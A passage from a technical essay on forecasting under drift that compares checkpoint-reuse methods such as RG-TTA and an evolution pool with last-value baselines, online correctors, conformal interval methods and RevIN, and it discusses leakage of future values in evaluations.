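The pool also helped all seven networks more at the shorter horizon. For PatchTST, it lowered the error by 11% at 30 days but by only 2.5% at 60. A random walk would produce this pattern, because the further ahead the forecast, the more of its error comes from future steps that no model can predict. Kumar and colleagues used horizons of 96 to 720 days, at which any gain should be smaller still.

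The baseline in the pool's experiments may explain the rest. It is a single live model that takes one gradient step every 30 or 60 days, so it can fall far behind the current rate. Judging by the reported model sizes, the pool held about three forecasters at the 30-day horizon and two at the 60-day horizon, and each stays close to the level on which it was trained. When the rate returns to an old level, an old forecaster may do better than a live model that lags behind. This can happen without true regimes, since a one-dimensional random walk often passes its old levels. It is also consistent with the derivation above, which compares checkpoints with a live model that makes full use of the data.

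Exchange rates are recorded almost without noise, so if they follow a random walk, the best gain is close to 1 and the best forecast is the last value. Neither paper includes this forecast in its comparison. Ait Yahia and colleagues do, and none of the linear models they fitted to the eight exchange-rate series beat it. At 96 days, the last-value forecast had a squared error of 0.081, compared with 0.084 for the best linear model. At 720 days, the errors were 0.810 and 0.916.

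Those errors are not directly comparable with the pool's, because the series and the scaling differ, but the growth of the error with the horizon is still informative. For a random walk, the mean squared error of repeating the last value for H days is proportional to H + 1, so going from 30 to 60 days should multiply it by 61/31 = 1.97. SegRNN's error grew by a factor of 2.06, from 0.193 to 0.397, so SegRNN may be doing little more than repeating the last value. Chronos 2, a large pretrained forecaster used without any training on this series, had an error of 0.298, about the same as SegRNN with the pool, so good forecasts here evidently do not require a memory of the series' earlier regimes.

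In *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (2026), four machine-learning methods failed to beat a random walk at forecasting the exchange rate between the US and Canadian dollars, and their forecasts depended mostly on the latest value. *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals* (2026) also found no model that beat the no-change forecast at any of its four horizons, though the gap narrowed at longer ones. Slow live models therefore explain the pool's results better than regimes in exchange rates do.

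### The pool at a horizon of one step

*Continuous Evolution Pool* includes a separate experiment on gradual drift, using the same eight datasets and a one-step horizon. Adding the pool to six networks gave 48 comparisons. To three decimals, the error stayed the same in 29 of them, fell in 8 and rose in 11. Most of these changes were smaller than the variation between runs. The paper concludes that short-term forecasting does not need sophisticated techniques for gradual drift.

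On exchange rates, the pool lowered TCN's error by 24% at the longer horizons but left its one-step error unchanged at 0.033. Both experiments use the same data, so the type of drift cannot explain the difference. At a horizon of one step, the live model updates every day, so it has little time to become outdated.

Daily updates also make the pool less likely to add forecasters. The short-term part of a forecaster's address moves a fifth of the way towards each new window, so it mainly reflects about the last five windows, which span five days at a one-day horizon and 150 days at a 30-day horizon. With daily updates, the address follows a slow drift so closely that the drift rarely gets three standard deviations away from it.

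Even the best of these networks probably did worse than the last-value forecast. If the last-value forecast would have about the same error at 30 days as SegRNN (0.193), its one-step error would be about 0.193/15.5 = 0.012, far below 0.033.

### Correcting forecasts as data arrive

For a stream that keeps drifting, the operator can leave the network unchanged and correct its output with a small model that learns from each new true value. In *Training on the Future*, Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini (2026) compared two such correctors with four published test-time adaptation methods that use gradient steps. Each forecast covered 24 steps. The correctors learned from a forecast only after all 24 true values had arrived, while the published methods could also learn from the first few as they arrived.

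The first corrector is a bank of recursive least squares filters. Each filter calculates

corrected forecast = w₁ · forecast + w₂ + w₃ · (last value − daily average) + w₄ · (value one day earlier − daily average)

The weights start at 1, 0, 0 and 0, which leaves the forecast unchanged. Each new true value then changes them by a gain times the error, as in a Kalman filter. The bank runs six filters with forgetting factors ranging from 0.99, which gives a memory of about 100 steps, to 1, which discounts no past data. Its output is the median of the six corrected forecasts and the uncorrected one.

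The second corrector, ELF-mix, fits a linear forecaster to the incoming data and combines its forecasts with the network's, giving more weight to whichever has had the smaller errors. The table gives squared errors on standardised data.

| Method | Transformer, 15-minute | Transformer, hourly | Weather | Electricity | Road traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 1.801 | 1.120 | 1.043 | 71.84 | 2.574 |
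| Value one day earlier | 0.963 | 1.484 | 1.768 | 6.456 | 0.783 |
| Network without adaptation | 1.524 | 1.373 | 0.655 | 4.755 | 0.413 |
| Best of the four published methods | 0.617 | 1.386 | 0.648 | 4.807 | 0.412 |
| Bank of filters | 0.661 | 1.508 | 0.624 | 4.758 | 0.410 |
| ELF-mix | 0.562 | 1.065 | 0.610 | – | – |

Adaptation helped greatly on the 15-minute transformer series. On the other four datasets, no published method achieved a statistically significant improvement of more than 0.5% over its own unadapted network. ELF-mix had the lowest error on all three datasets it was run on, but it is too slow for hundreds of series at once. The bank takes only 56 microseconds per step for seven series.

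Adaptation can also make forecasts worse. When Fentazi and colleagues delayed the true values by four times the horizon on the hourly transformer series, the bank's error rose to 1.75, above the unadapted network's 1.37. ELF-mix reached 1.33 because it gave more weight to the network as its own forecaster got worse. An operator should therefore keep both the unadapted network and the last value in the comparison.

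Fentazi and colleagues use a median because late feedback makes past losses a poor guide to which filter to trust. A filter chosen by past loss stays in use after it begins to fail, until the true values arrive. They argue that learned weights have the same weakness, which would also apply to the loss-based weights in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*. Picking the filter with the lowest past loss gave an error of 2.75 on the hourly transformer series, compared with 1.17 for the median, and 10.52 on weather, compared with 0.80. The exception was electricity, where the fastest forgetting was best throughout and picking by loss beat the median by 10%.

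The best forgetting factor varied with the dataset and the network, and longer delays favoured slower forgetting. In a pure random walk, delay would not change the best gain, because the current estimate is the best forecast for any future step. So some of the drift in these series probably fades before a delayed correction can take effect.

### Lasting drift or a slow season

Slow seasonal drift can look like a random walk for months. Besides running a formal test for recurrence, the operator can make two simple comparisons, but both need at least two years of data to reveal an annual cycle.

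| Comparison | Drift without return | Slow seasonal drift | Separate recurring regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared difference between two months' levels, by time between them | keeps growing | grows for six months, then falls until twelve | levels off |
| Error of saved models on new data, by age of the model | keeps growing | grows, then falls again at about one year | depends on the regime in which the model was saved |

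The second comparison is more informative because it tests the whole rule, not just the level. If the newest model is almost always the best and older ones perform steadily worse with age, storing checkpoints is unlikely to help.

A third sign is that a forecast that simply repeats the last value is hard to beat. In the comparison by Fentazi and colleagues, repeating the last value gave better forecasts than repeating the value from one day earlier on the hourly transformer series and on weather, but much worse ones on the other three datasets. A better result for the last value shows by itself only that changes in level outweigh the daily cycle, and those changes may still be seasonal.

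When drift is seasonal, last year's data can help because the coming changes are partly predictable. Suppose evening demand on days with 50 GW at noon swings smoothly between 50 and 55 GW over the year, with daily noise of 1 GW. The level then changes by up to 0.043 GW a day, and a live estimate with gain K lags by up to 0.043/K GW. The best constant gain is about 0.15, which leaves an avoidable squared error of about 0.12 GW².

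The operator could instead average the 61 days centred on the same date last year. This average does not lag, because it includes the days that followed that date. If the seasons repeat exactly, its avoidable error is about 0.02 GW², and the total squared error falls from 1.12 to 1.02 GW², or by 9%. But if the two years typically differ by 0.3 GW, the difference adds 0.09 GW² and removes almost all of the gain.

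A model that takes the day of the year as an input needs several years of data to learn the same curve, but a checkpoint may need only one year if the store keeps it that long.

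## Changes in variance only

A variance-only shift changes how widely values spread around their average but not the average. In the demand example, the load at 18:00 after a noon value of 50 GW still averages 55 GW, but its standard deviation doubles from 1 to 2 GW. The forecaster's errors grow immediately, but no checkpoint can bring them back down because the best point forecast is still 55 GW.

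This follows from the earlier decomposition of expected squared error into noise and the model's own error. The two add up without a cross term because y − m(x) averages zero at every input. The variance therefore determines the lowest error a forecaster can reach, but doesn't change which forecast reaches it.

Kumar and colleagues use the same fact to argue for reuse. In their two-regime example, a model trained only on regime A beats one trained on a mixture by (μ_A − μ_mix)², where μ_A is the mean in regime A and μ_mix is the mean of the mixed data. If the regimes differ only in variance, the two means are equal and the advantage is zero.

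### A doubled standard deviation

When the standard deviation doubles from 1 to 2 GW, the unavoidable squared error rises from 1 to 4 GW² for every model. A checkpoint from an earlier volatile period has an error of at least 4 GW², as does the live model.

A monitor will still raise an alarm. Suppose it reacts when the ten-day average of the squared error is two standard errors above normal, at 1 + 2 · √(2/10) = 1.89. After the change, a ten-day average exceeds this threshold about nine times in ten. Tests for a shift in the mean also become unreliable. The betting test for sudden shifts, set up for a standard deviation of 1 GW, had at most a 1% chance of ever reaching a capital of 100 without a shift in the mean. With a standard deviation of 2 GW, that bound rises to 0.01^(1/4), or 32%.

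The operator can look at the signed errors instead. Over 30 days, their average has a standard error of 2/√30 = 0.37 GW, so an average near zero makes a lasting bias of 1 GW unlikely. Errors can cancel out, for example if forecasts are too high on cold days and too low on warm ones, so the operator should also plot them against the inputs. Real biases take longer to detect in the noisier data. By the earlier rule n = 16σ²/b², a bias of 1 GW now takes 64 days instead of 16.

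### A similarity score at its threshold

RG-TTA's similarity score changes even when only the variance changes. The table compares a stored batch of 750 independent normal values (standard deviation 1) with three new batches of the same size. It leaves out sampling error, except that it uses the expected range of 750 normal values, about 6.3 standard deviations.

| New batch | KS | Wasserstein | Summary statistics | Variance ratio | Score |
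|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 2, both means 0 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation 3, both means 0 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Standard deviation 2, both means 50 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

Doubling the standard deviation puts the score almost exactly at the threshold of 0.75, so whether the stored checkpoint becomes a candidate depends on chance. Tripling the standard deviation excludes the checkpoint. The best forecast is the same in all three rows, so including or excluding the checkpoint should not affect accuracy. If the checkpoint becomes a candidate, the loss gate will usually reject it, because both models have about the same error on the new batch.

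However, the score also sets the learning rate, and this can do harm. If the store holds only calm batches, a score of 0.75 makes the learning rate 17% higher than a perfect match would, when more noise requires a lower one. In the earlier example of a slowly drifting mean, doubling the standard deviation of the noise lowers the best gain from 0.095 to 0.049, because each new observation carries less information about the mean.

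### The synthetic volatility series

Kumar and colleagues tested their methods on a synthetic series whose volatility changes smoothly while the rule for the mean stays the same. Regime-guided methods had the lowest error in only one of 16 configurations of network and horizon (6%), compared with the 50% expected if all six methods were equally good. Retraining from scratch on all accumulated data beat the regime-guided methods in 83% of configurations, and the regime-guided methods had a median error 40% higher than retraining.

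The paper's explanation is that checkpoints do not help when the temporal patterns stay the same. That would account for a tie with plain adaptation, but not for losing almost every comparison. The methods more likely did worse because they fitted noise. If the rule never changes, all old data remain valid and retraining on them averages out the noise, whereas updates on the latest batch partly fit it. This is a conjecture, because the paper's experiments with the learning-rate rule did not include this series.

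The contradiction mentioned earlier concerns this series: the paper reports that RG-TTA never loaded a checkpoint on synthetic data, but also that it did 196% worse than plain adaptation where it loaded checkpoints here. The count of zero may be wrong, because the loading rates for the six real datasets add up to about 147 batches, while the stated total is 159. Either way, reuse explains little of the poor result. Even a dozen harmful loads among the series' 480 batches would raise the average error by only about 5%, if those batches were otherwise typical.

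### Intervals under a change of variance

Variance regimes do matter for prediction intervals. With a standard deviation of 1 GW and normal errors, a 95% interval is the point forecast ± 1.96 GW. If the standard deviation doubles, the same interval covers only about 67% of outcomes, and outcomes are expected to fall outside it on 119 days a year instead of 18. The operator has to double the interval's width to restore 95% coverage. If the standard deviation then returns to 1 GW, the wider interval covers more than 99.9% of outcomes but is twice as wide as necessary, so the operator may pay for unneeded reserve capacity.

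Reusing an earlier volatile regime can help here, but only briefly. On average, it takes about six independent forecast errors to establish, at odds of 100 to 1, that the standard deviation is 2 GW rather than 1 GW. An estimate of the new standard deviation from those six errors alone is typically off by about 29%, while a large store of errors from the last volatile period gives it almost exactly. After 50 new errors, the estimate is off by only about 10%. Reuse therefore helps most when volatile periods are short and frequent.

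A volatility model needs no stored regimes. The most common one, GARCH(1,1), which the economist Tim Bollerslev introduced in 1986, updates the variance after each error e:

σ²_t = ω + a · e²_{t−1} + b · σ²_{t−1}

With ω = 0.05, a = 0.15 and b = 0.80, the long-run variance is 0.05/(1 − 0.95) = 1. A single error of 3 GW raises the next day's variance from 1 to 2.2 and widens the 95% interval to about ± 2.9 GW. If the true variance rises to 4 and stays there, the model's variance averages 2.5 after five days but levels off at 3.25, because the fitted parameters pull it towards the old long-run value. The operator then has to refit the parameters.

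### Conformal intervals that adapt

Conformal methods build intervals from a forecaster's past errors without assuming a normal distribution. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, uses the 95% quantile of the absolute errors on a calibration set as the half-width. As *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection* (2026) points out, new errors never affect these intervals. If half the calibration errors come from a calm regime and half from a volatile one, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 GW, the half-width is 3.3 GW. Coverage then averages about 95%, but it is too high in the calm regime (99.9%) and too low in the volatile one (90%). *ResCP* (2025) also warns that conformal intervals can be too wide when the size of the errors varies.

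Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) changes the target level after every outcome:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − M_t)

Here α is the desired share of misses, α_t is the level used at time t, γ is a step size, and M_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.02, a miss lowers the level by 0.019, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises the level by 0.001.

For any data, the share of misses over T forecasts is within (1 + γ)/(γT) of α. With γ = 0.02, it takes 5,100 forecasts to guarantee a share within one percentage point of α. The guarantee allows too many misses in volatile periods if calm periods have too few, and it requires an infinitely wide interval whenever α_t falls to zero. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, avoid infinite intervals by keeping the level at or above 0.005. With only calm errors in the store,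 that limits the half-width to 2.8 GW, which covers about 84% of outcomes after the standard deviation doubles. Coverage recovers fully only as volatile errors enter the store.

Opoku and Banahene compared several methods on simulated series in which four regimes with different cycles and noise levels recurred every 480 steps. The target was 90%.

| Method | Average gap from 90% within a regime, percentage points | Average width |
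|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 8.4 | 3.19 |
| ACI | 3.4 | 3.23 |
| ACI, with more weight on errors from periods with similar cycles | 2.8 | 3.24 |
| Conformal PID, which adjusts the width directly | 1.3 | 3.24 |
| ACI on errors divided by the average of the last 20 | 0.8 | 3.41 |
| ACI using only errors from the true regime | 0.9 | 3.22 |

Scaling by the last 20 errors matched the coverage of a method that knew the true regime, but its intervals were 6% wider. The similarity weights closed only about a quarter of the gap between ordinary ACI and the method that knew the regime. Many of the windows used to measure similarity crossed a boundary between regimes and so mixed two patterns.

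On nine public series, the similarity weights gave no better coverage than ACI. The method describes which cycles are strong in a window but not where the window falls in each cycle, so it cannot match a winter to the previous winter. In one test on German electricity, calendar-based weights narrowed the intervals by 23% at equal coverage, but they did not beat ACI across the nine series.

### Errors from similar past periods

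Recent errors can be the wrong ones to use. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) gives the example of a heatwave that resembles one from two years ago more than the weather of two days ago. HopCPT, the method that Auer, Gauch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for Time Series with Modern Hopfield Networks*, introduced for such cases, stores past inputs and errors and works in three steps:

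1. A small network encodes the current inputs and compares them with all stored ones.
2. The comparison gives each past error a weight, close to zero for dissimilar situations.
3. The 5% and 95% quantiles of the weighted errors, added to the point forecast, form a 90% interval.

The network is trained to predict the size of each error from the sizes of the others, so it learns a similarity that is useful for intervals, whereas RG-TTA's score has a fixed formula. The table gives average interval widths for a 90% coverage target, with the actual coverage in brackets.

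| Data and forecaster | HopCPT | ACI | More weight on recent errors | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar radiation, decision trees | 37.7 (90.1%) | 67.1 (90.1%) | 159.9 (89.8%) | 170.2 (90.6%) |
| Solar radiation, recurrent network | 17.9 (90.1%) | – | 28.2 (89.9%) | 33.0 (90.7%) |
| Air quality, decision trees | 85.6 (91.7%) | 186.4 (89.9%) | 224.8 (89.6%) | 196.5 (87.2%) |
| Air quality, recurrent network | 62.7 (89.8%) | – | 62.4 (89.8%) | 63.0 (90.4%) |
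| River flow, recurrent network | 1.39 (90.1%) | – | 1.94 (90.0%) | 2.08 (90.9%) |

The gains are largest for solar radiation, where errors are small at night and large under broken cloud. The time of day and the weather explain much of that difference, so a forecaster that also predicts the size of its errors from these inputs might achieve a similar gain. For air quality, the gain disappeared with the better forecaster.

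HopCPT also needs a lot of data. Sun and Yu (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points*, tested it on only 300 steps of hourly electricity demand, and it covered 86.5% instead of the target 90%. Their own method, CPTC, keeps a separate store of errors and a separate ACI level for each regime, such as day and night. CPTC covered 91.2% and ACI covered 89.8%. Sun and Yu class ACI as invalid because it missed the target by 0.2 points, but its intervals had an average width of 46, compared with 140 for CPTC. The widths varied so much between series that neither average is reliable. On road traffic, CPTC had the narrower intervals, with a width of 8 compared with 28 for ACI.

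On three synthetic datasets, mislabelling the regime in half of all steps left CPTC's coverage almost unchanged and made its intervals 4 to 11% wider. Using the wrong checkpoint can harm a point forecast far more, as the example with opposite coefficients showed.

A more recent method, which Heurich, Granz and Landgraf (2026), in *RareCP*, describe, uses several learned similarity measures and keeps only the closest past errors. They score intervals by their width plus a penalty for misses, which for an 80% interval is ten times the distance by which the true value falls outside. On ten datasets, with the pretrained forecaster TiRex, the average results were:

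| Method | Width | Coverage | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACI | 0.38 | 80% | 0.69 |
| HopCPT | 0.38 | 78% | 0.70 |
| RareCP | 0.38 | 80% | 0.61 |
| TiRex's own intervals | 0.39 | 80% | 0.59 |

RareCP's intervals were as wide on average as ACI's but better distributed, narrower in calm periods and wider in volatile ones. TiRex's own intervals did slightly better still, without storing past errors. On a larger set of 22 datasets, RareCP's coverage fell to 75% and its score was 1.01, compared with 0.83 for TiRex. Using several similarity measures instead of one contributed only about 2 points of RareCP's 23.6% improvement over equal weights, so most of the gain came from learning which past errors are relevant.

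### Rescaling each window

A change of scale can also disturb a point forecaster, because a neural network may respond badly to inputs outside the range it was trained on. Reversible instance normalisation (RevIN) removes this problem without stored models. For each forecast, it takes five steps:

1. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation s of the look-back window, subtract μ from every value and divide by s.
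2. Multiply by g and add h, two learned numbers that are the same for every window.
3. Run the network on the result.
4. Subtract h from the network's output and divide by g.
5. Multiply by s and add μ.

With g = 1 and h = 0, if the window has a mean of 50 GW and a standard deviation of 5 GW, a network output of 1.2 becomes a forecast of 50 + 5 × 1.2 = 56 GW. If every value in the window doubles, the rescaled window is the same, so the output is still 1.2 and the forecast is 112 GW. In a linear network without a constant term, dividing by the standard deviation s and later multiplying by it cancel out, so only other networks benefit from this scaling.

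RevIN can also introduce a small bias when only the noise changes. Suppose the output of 1.2 comes from a calendar input and represents a regular evening peak 6 GW above the average. If the noise in the window rises from 1 to 2 GW while the daily cycle stays the same, s rises from 5 to √28 ≈ 5.29 GW. The forecast peak rises to 6.35 GW above the average, although the real peak has not changed.

Berthelier and colleagues tested which steps help, using a Transformer that forecast the next 24 hours from the previous 168. The table gives squared errors for new dates and for users or sensors absent from the training data.

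| Scaling | Electricity | Solar power | Road traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.16 | 2.74 | 14.44 |
| One mean and standard deviation for all training data | 23.55 | 2.35 | 6.51 |
| RevIN | 0.93 | 1.31 | 7.30 |
| RevIN without steps 2 and 4 | 0.93 | 1.31 | 7.30 |
| The same, with the training error measured before step 5 | 0.59 | 1.30 | 7.27 |

Steps 2 and 4 made no difference. Measuring the training error on the rescaled values lowered the error on the electricity data by another 37%. Berthelier and colleagues suggest that using rescaled values gives small-scale and large-scale windows equal weight. On the original scale, a window with twice the standard deviation counts about four times as much.

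Much of RevIN's gain on the electricity data came from differences between users rather than changes over time. For users already seen in training, RevIN lowered the error from 20.56 to 8.52, a factor of 2.4 instead of 25. On road traffic data, whose distribution varied little, RevIN did worse than ordinary scaling.

RevIN does not correct a change in the rule linking past to future. The two series with coefficients of 0.8 and −0.8 have the same mean and variance, so rescaling does not remove the difference between them. RevIN also discards information about the level. If demand cannot rise above 65 GW, a window that ends at 64 GW needs a different forecast from one of the same shape that ends at 50 GW, but after rescaling the network receives the same input for both. Steps 2 and 4 cannot restore the difference, because g and h are the same for both windows.

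In *DeepBooTS*, Liang, Chen and colleagues argue that such scaling eases shifts in the mean but leaves the variance unstable. Step 1 gives every input window a variance of 1, so the remaining instability must come from the difference in variance between the window and the hours that follow it. They propose combining many small predictors, which can reduce the variation in the model's predictions but not the noise in the data, a separate term in their decomposition of the error.

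### When variance does affect the point forecast

Volatile data make learning harder even if the rule stays the same. Suppose the operator estimates a constant level from 30 calm days and 30 volatile ones, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 GW. A plain average of all 60 days has an error variance of 0.042, compared with 0.033 for the calm days alone. Weighting each day by the inverse of its variance reduces the error variance to 0.027.

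A checkpoint saved before a volatile period can therefore be slightly better than a live model that has kept adapting through it. With a gain of 0.095 and a constant mean, the live model's avoidable squared error rises from 0.05 to 0.20, while the checkpoint's stays at 0.05. Loading the checkpoint would lower the total error from 4.20 to 4.05, a reduction of less than 4%, whereas RG-TTA's loss gate requires 30%. Lowering the learning rate during volatile periods would achieve much of the same improvement without storing checkpoints.

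The best point forecast can also depend on the variance if the operator minimises something other than squared error. If a shortfall of 1 GW costs nine times as much as a surplus of 1 GW, the cheapest forecast is the 90% quantile, m + 1.28σ. When σ doubles from 1 to 2 GW, the cheapest forecast moves from 1.28 to 2.56 GW above the mean, and keeping the old forecast costs 26% more than using the new one. A checkpoint trained on this cost in an earlier volatile period could help, but so could a good estimate of σ.

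A change in variance can change the mean. Many forecasters work with the logarithm of demand. If that logarithm is normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, average demand is exp(μ + s²/2). When s rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and μ stays the same, average demand rises by 1.5%, or about 0.75 GW at 50 GW. Limits on output have a similar effect. A solar plant that usually runs near full capacity can fall far below its usual output but hardly rise above it, so more variable cloud lowers its average output.

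## Testing whether reuse caused the improvement

A system that stores checkpoints usually differs from its competitor in other ways. It may take larger gradient steps, take more of them, or skip updates on unusual data, and any of these can lower the error even if no earlier regime is reused. To show that reuse caused an improvement, the operator has to compare two systems that differ only in their access to checkpoints. When making a forecast, neither system may have learned from values that were still in the future.

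### How future values leak into a test

Fentazi and colleagues propose a rule for tests with delayed feedback. A model may learn from a forecast issued at step s only from step s + d onwards, where d is at least the forecast horizon H. With hourly steps, a 24-hour forecast has d = 30 if meter readings take another six hours to be verified.

Many earlier tests in effect used d = 1. With hourly data and H = 24, the model in such a test makes a new forecast every hour. One hour after each forecast, it trains on all 24 true values, even though 23 of them have yet to occur. The next forecast covers those 23 hours plus one more, so the model has already trained on 23 of the 24 values it is about to predict. Fentazi and colleagues trace this practice to tests modelled on *Learning Fast and Slow for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2022), which introduced the forecaster FSNet.

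Removing the leak can reverse a result. On one hourly transformer series, three simple correction methods beat a forecast that repeats the last value when d = 1, but none did when d = 24. The leak inflated the apparent gains of such methods by up to 110%. *Act Now* (2024) also reports that online updates may make forecasts worse when the test has no leak.

Leaking future values into a test of reuse can bias the result for or against reuse. If a live model trains on tomorrow's demand, it seems to adapt as soon as a factory reopens, so a saved checkpoint seems useless. But a system that uses the same values to choose a checkpoint seems to recognise the regime before it returns, which makes reuse look more effective than it is.

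Updating in batches does not always prevent leaks. Wang and colleagues discuss COSA, a method that learns from the true values for one batch of forecasts before it corrects later ones. With batches of 24 hourly forecasts and H = 96, the true values for one batch cover hours 1 to 119. The first forecast of the next batch covers hours 25 to 120, so 95 of its hours are also in the earlier batch. Fentazi and colleagues nevertheless describe COSA's protocol as free of leaks, so an operator should check the timestamps.

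One safeguard is to space the forecasts H steps apart, as *Continuous Evolution Pool* does. Every true value for one forecast is then available before the next, but the test contains fewer forecasts. The alternative is to forecast at every step and delay each update until s + d. Some methods also learn from the true values for the hours that have already passed. According to Li and colleagues, Act-Now combines these with provisional values for an immediate update, and learns in parallel from older forecasts whose true values are all available.

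*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) describes less obvious leaks, such as smoothing or scaling the whole series before splitting it into training and test data. *An Efficient Model Maintenance Approach for MLOps* has two such leaks, one in SimReuse's scaling and one in its choice of segment length.

### Baselines and equal tuning

Each baseline in the table can rule out a different explanation for a system's success.

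| Forecaster to include | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Last value, and the value one day or week earlier | Both networks are worse than a trivial forecast |
| The network without updates | Updating itself does harm |
| The live model at its own best learning rate (the no-reuse baseline) | The live model was badly tuned |
| The live model with a higher fixed learning rate | Larger steps caused the gain |
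| Retraining, on a schedule and after detected changes | Fresh data would have worked as well |
| A pretrained forecasting model | A general model would have worked as well |
| The full system with checkpoint loading switched off | Other parts of the system caused the gain |
| The full system with a randomly chosen checkpoint | Any older model would have worked as well |

Switching off checkpoint loading is the most direct test, because it changes nothing else. If the system also sets learning rates by similarity, the operator can randomly shuffle those rates across batches. This keeps the average rate the same, but the rates no longer depend on similarity.

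In the one-parameter demand example, the apparent benefit of reusing a checkpoint depends on how well the operator tuned the live model. When the ratio returned to 1.10, five gradient steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 cut the live model's error to about 0.15 GW. At a learning rate of 0.00002, about 2.9 GW would remain. A perfect checkpoint therefore seems to remove 0.02 GW² of squared error in the first case and 8.2 GW² in the second, although only the learning rate differs.

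The system that reuses earlier regimes and the baseline should be tuned with the same number of trial settings, on data from before the test. A single preset learning rate can make a baseline perform very badly. Fentazi and colleagues tried twelve settings for correctors that learn by gradient steps. Between three and eleven of the settings diverged, depending on the dataset and network, and the best setting also varied.

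The choice of starting network needs the same care. On electricity data, the bank of filters described earlier reduced one network's squared error by 95%, from 119.6 to 5.7. But the same type of network, trained differently, had an error of 4.8 without any adaptation.

Another leak is possible with pretrained models, because their training data may include the test series. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which one version of the pretrained forecaster Moirai was trained on 0.1% of the test data. For the largest model, this lowered the average percentage error by 34 percentage points. A model can also learn about the test period from related series, such as a neighbouring country's demand during the same cold spell.

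*TS-Arena* (2025) avoids both leaks by requiring forecasters to submit their forecasts before the true values exist. *fev-bench* (2025) points out that this means waiting months for results. An operator who already has demand data from after the pretrained model's release can test on that data instead.

### Where RG-TTA's gain came from

Kumar and colleagues tested each update method on 14 series, with four networks, four horizons and three random seeds. Averaging over the seeds leaves 224 configurations. One or another of the three regime-guided methods had the lowest error in 156 of them (69.6%), compared with the 50% expected by chance. RG-TTA itself beat plain adaptation in 150 configurations, and its error was 5.7% lower on average.

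The 224 configurations are not independent, because they share 14 series. But the regime-guided methods also won most configurations on 12 of the 14 series. If each series were a fair coin toss, a result at least this good would occur about 0.6% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The size of the gain depends on the averaging method. The 5.7% is an average of percentage changes, which gives every configuration equal weight. Averaging the squared errors first gives 192,922 for plain adaptation and 192,680 for RG-TTA, a difference of 0.1%. Large-scale synthetic series dominate these averages, since no real series had an average error above 176 with any of the six methods. By average squared error, RG-TTA was 3.4% better than plain adaptation at a horizon of 96 steps but 4.3% worse at 720, and it was 2.8% worse on the three synthetic series that the paper groups as recurring.

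A complete training pair for a 720-step forecast needs 816 rows, 96 of past values and 720 of future ones, but the initial training data had only 720 rows and each later batch had 750. The paper reports results at 720 steps without explaining how the networks learned to forecast that far ahead.

RG-TTA loaded a checkpoint on 159 of 6,672 batches (2.4%). It beat plain adaptation on 105 of these (66%), with a median improvement of 10.7%. On the other 6,513 batches, it beat plain adaptation 57% of the time, with a median improvement of 2.6%. The difference between the two groups does not isolate the effect of loading, because the loss gate selects batches on which the live model is doing badly, and RG-TTA's other features were active in both groups.

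Kumar and colleagues report that disabling checkpoints has a negligible effect on overall accuracy. This is the right comparison, but it could hardly have detected a benefit on real data because, as in the test of store size, the two transformer series contribute very little to the average error. Even if disabling checkpoints had doubled the error on both series, the average of 13,624 would have risen by only about 0.1%.

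A rough calculation suggests that the benefit of reuse was small on real data too. On one of the 15-minute transformer series, RG-TTA loaded a checkpoint on about 7% of batches and did 16.9% better than plain adaptation on those batches. If their errors were typical, they contributed 0.07 × 16.9 = 1.2 percentage points to the total improvement of 13.6%. Some of those 1.2 points would have come from the learning rate, although a good checkpoint could also have helped on later batches.

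The results on the synthetic series support the same conclusion. Regime-guided methods won all 16 configurations on the series that alternates among three regimes, and RG-TTA again loaded no checkpoint. They also won 62% of configurations on a series with no regime changes and 81% on one with slow drift, neither of which has an earlier regime to return to.

**Learning rate and early stopping.** Kumar and colleagues varied how strongly similarity affects the learning rate of a small recurrent network. The table gives their results, with the middle column showing the rate for a completely unfamiliar batch as a multiple of the standard rate.

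| Method | Highest learning rate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adaptation, 20 steps | 1.00 | 15,515 |
| RG-TTA, similarity has no effect | 1.00 | 16,068 |
| RG-TTA, weak effect | 1.33 | 14,601 |
| RG-TTA, standard setting | 1.67 | 13,624 |
| RG-TTA, strong effect | 2.00 | 12,881 |
| RG-TTA, strongest effect tested | 2.50 | 11,966 |

Kumar and colleagues take the steady improvement as evidence that similarity is informative. They argue that a higher fixed rate could not explain it, but they did not test one. As on the shock series, the standard rate may have been too low. One sign of this is that RG-TTA used all 25 permitted steps on 49% of batches, which means the loss had not levelled off.

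The contribution of early stopping is also uncertain. The paper credits it with a 12.2% reduction in error compared with a fixed 20 steps. But the fixed-step version has an error of 15,515, identical to that of plain adaptation, so it probably lacked the learning-rate rule as well. The 14.8% reduction on the shock series has the same problem. With the learning-rate rule switched off, early stopping did 3.6% worse than plain adaptation. It may help only with larger steps.

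Regime-guided methods beat retraining on all accumulated data in 120 of 168 configurations, with a median error 27% lower. With PatchTST, the largest of the three networks in this comparison, retraining did better 61% of the time. The comparison leaves out the linear network, DLinear, because retraining it failed in all 168 runs, which suggests a fault in the set-up. The paper doesn't compare regime-guided methods with a seasonal naive forecast or a pretrained model.

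As in the weather test, the streams were too short for an annual regime to return. The hourly streams covered about 11 months, including initial training, and those sampled every 15 minutes covered about 86 days.

### The pool under delayed feedback

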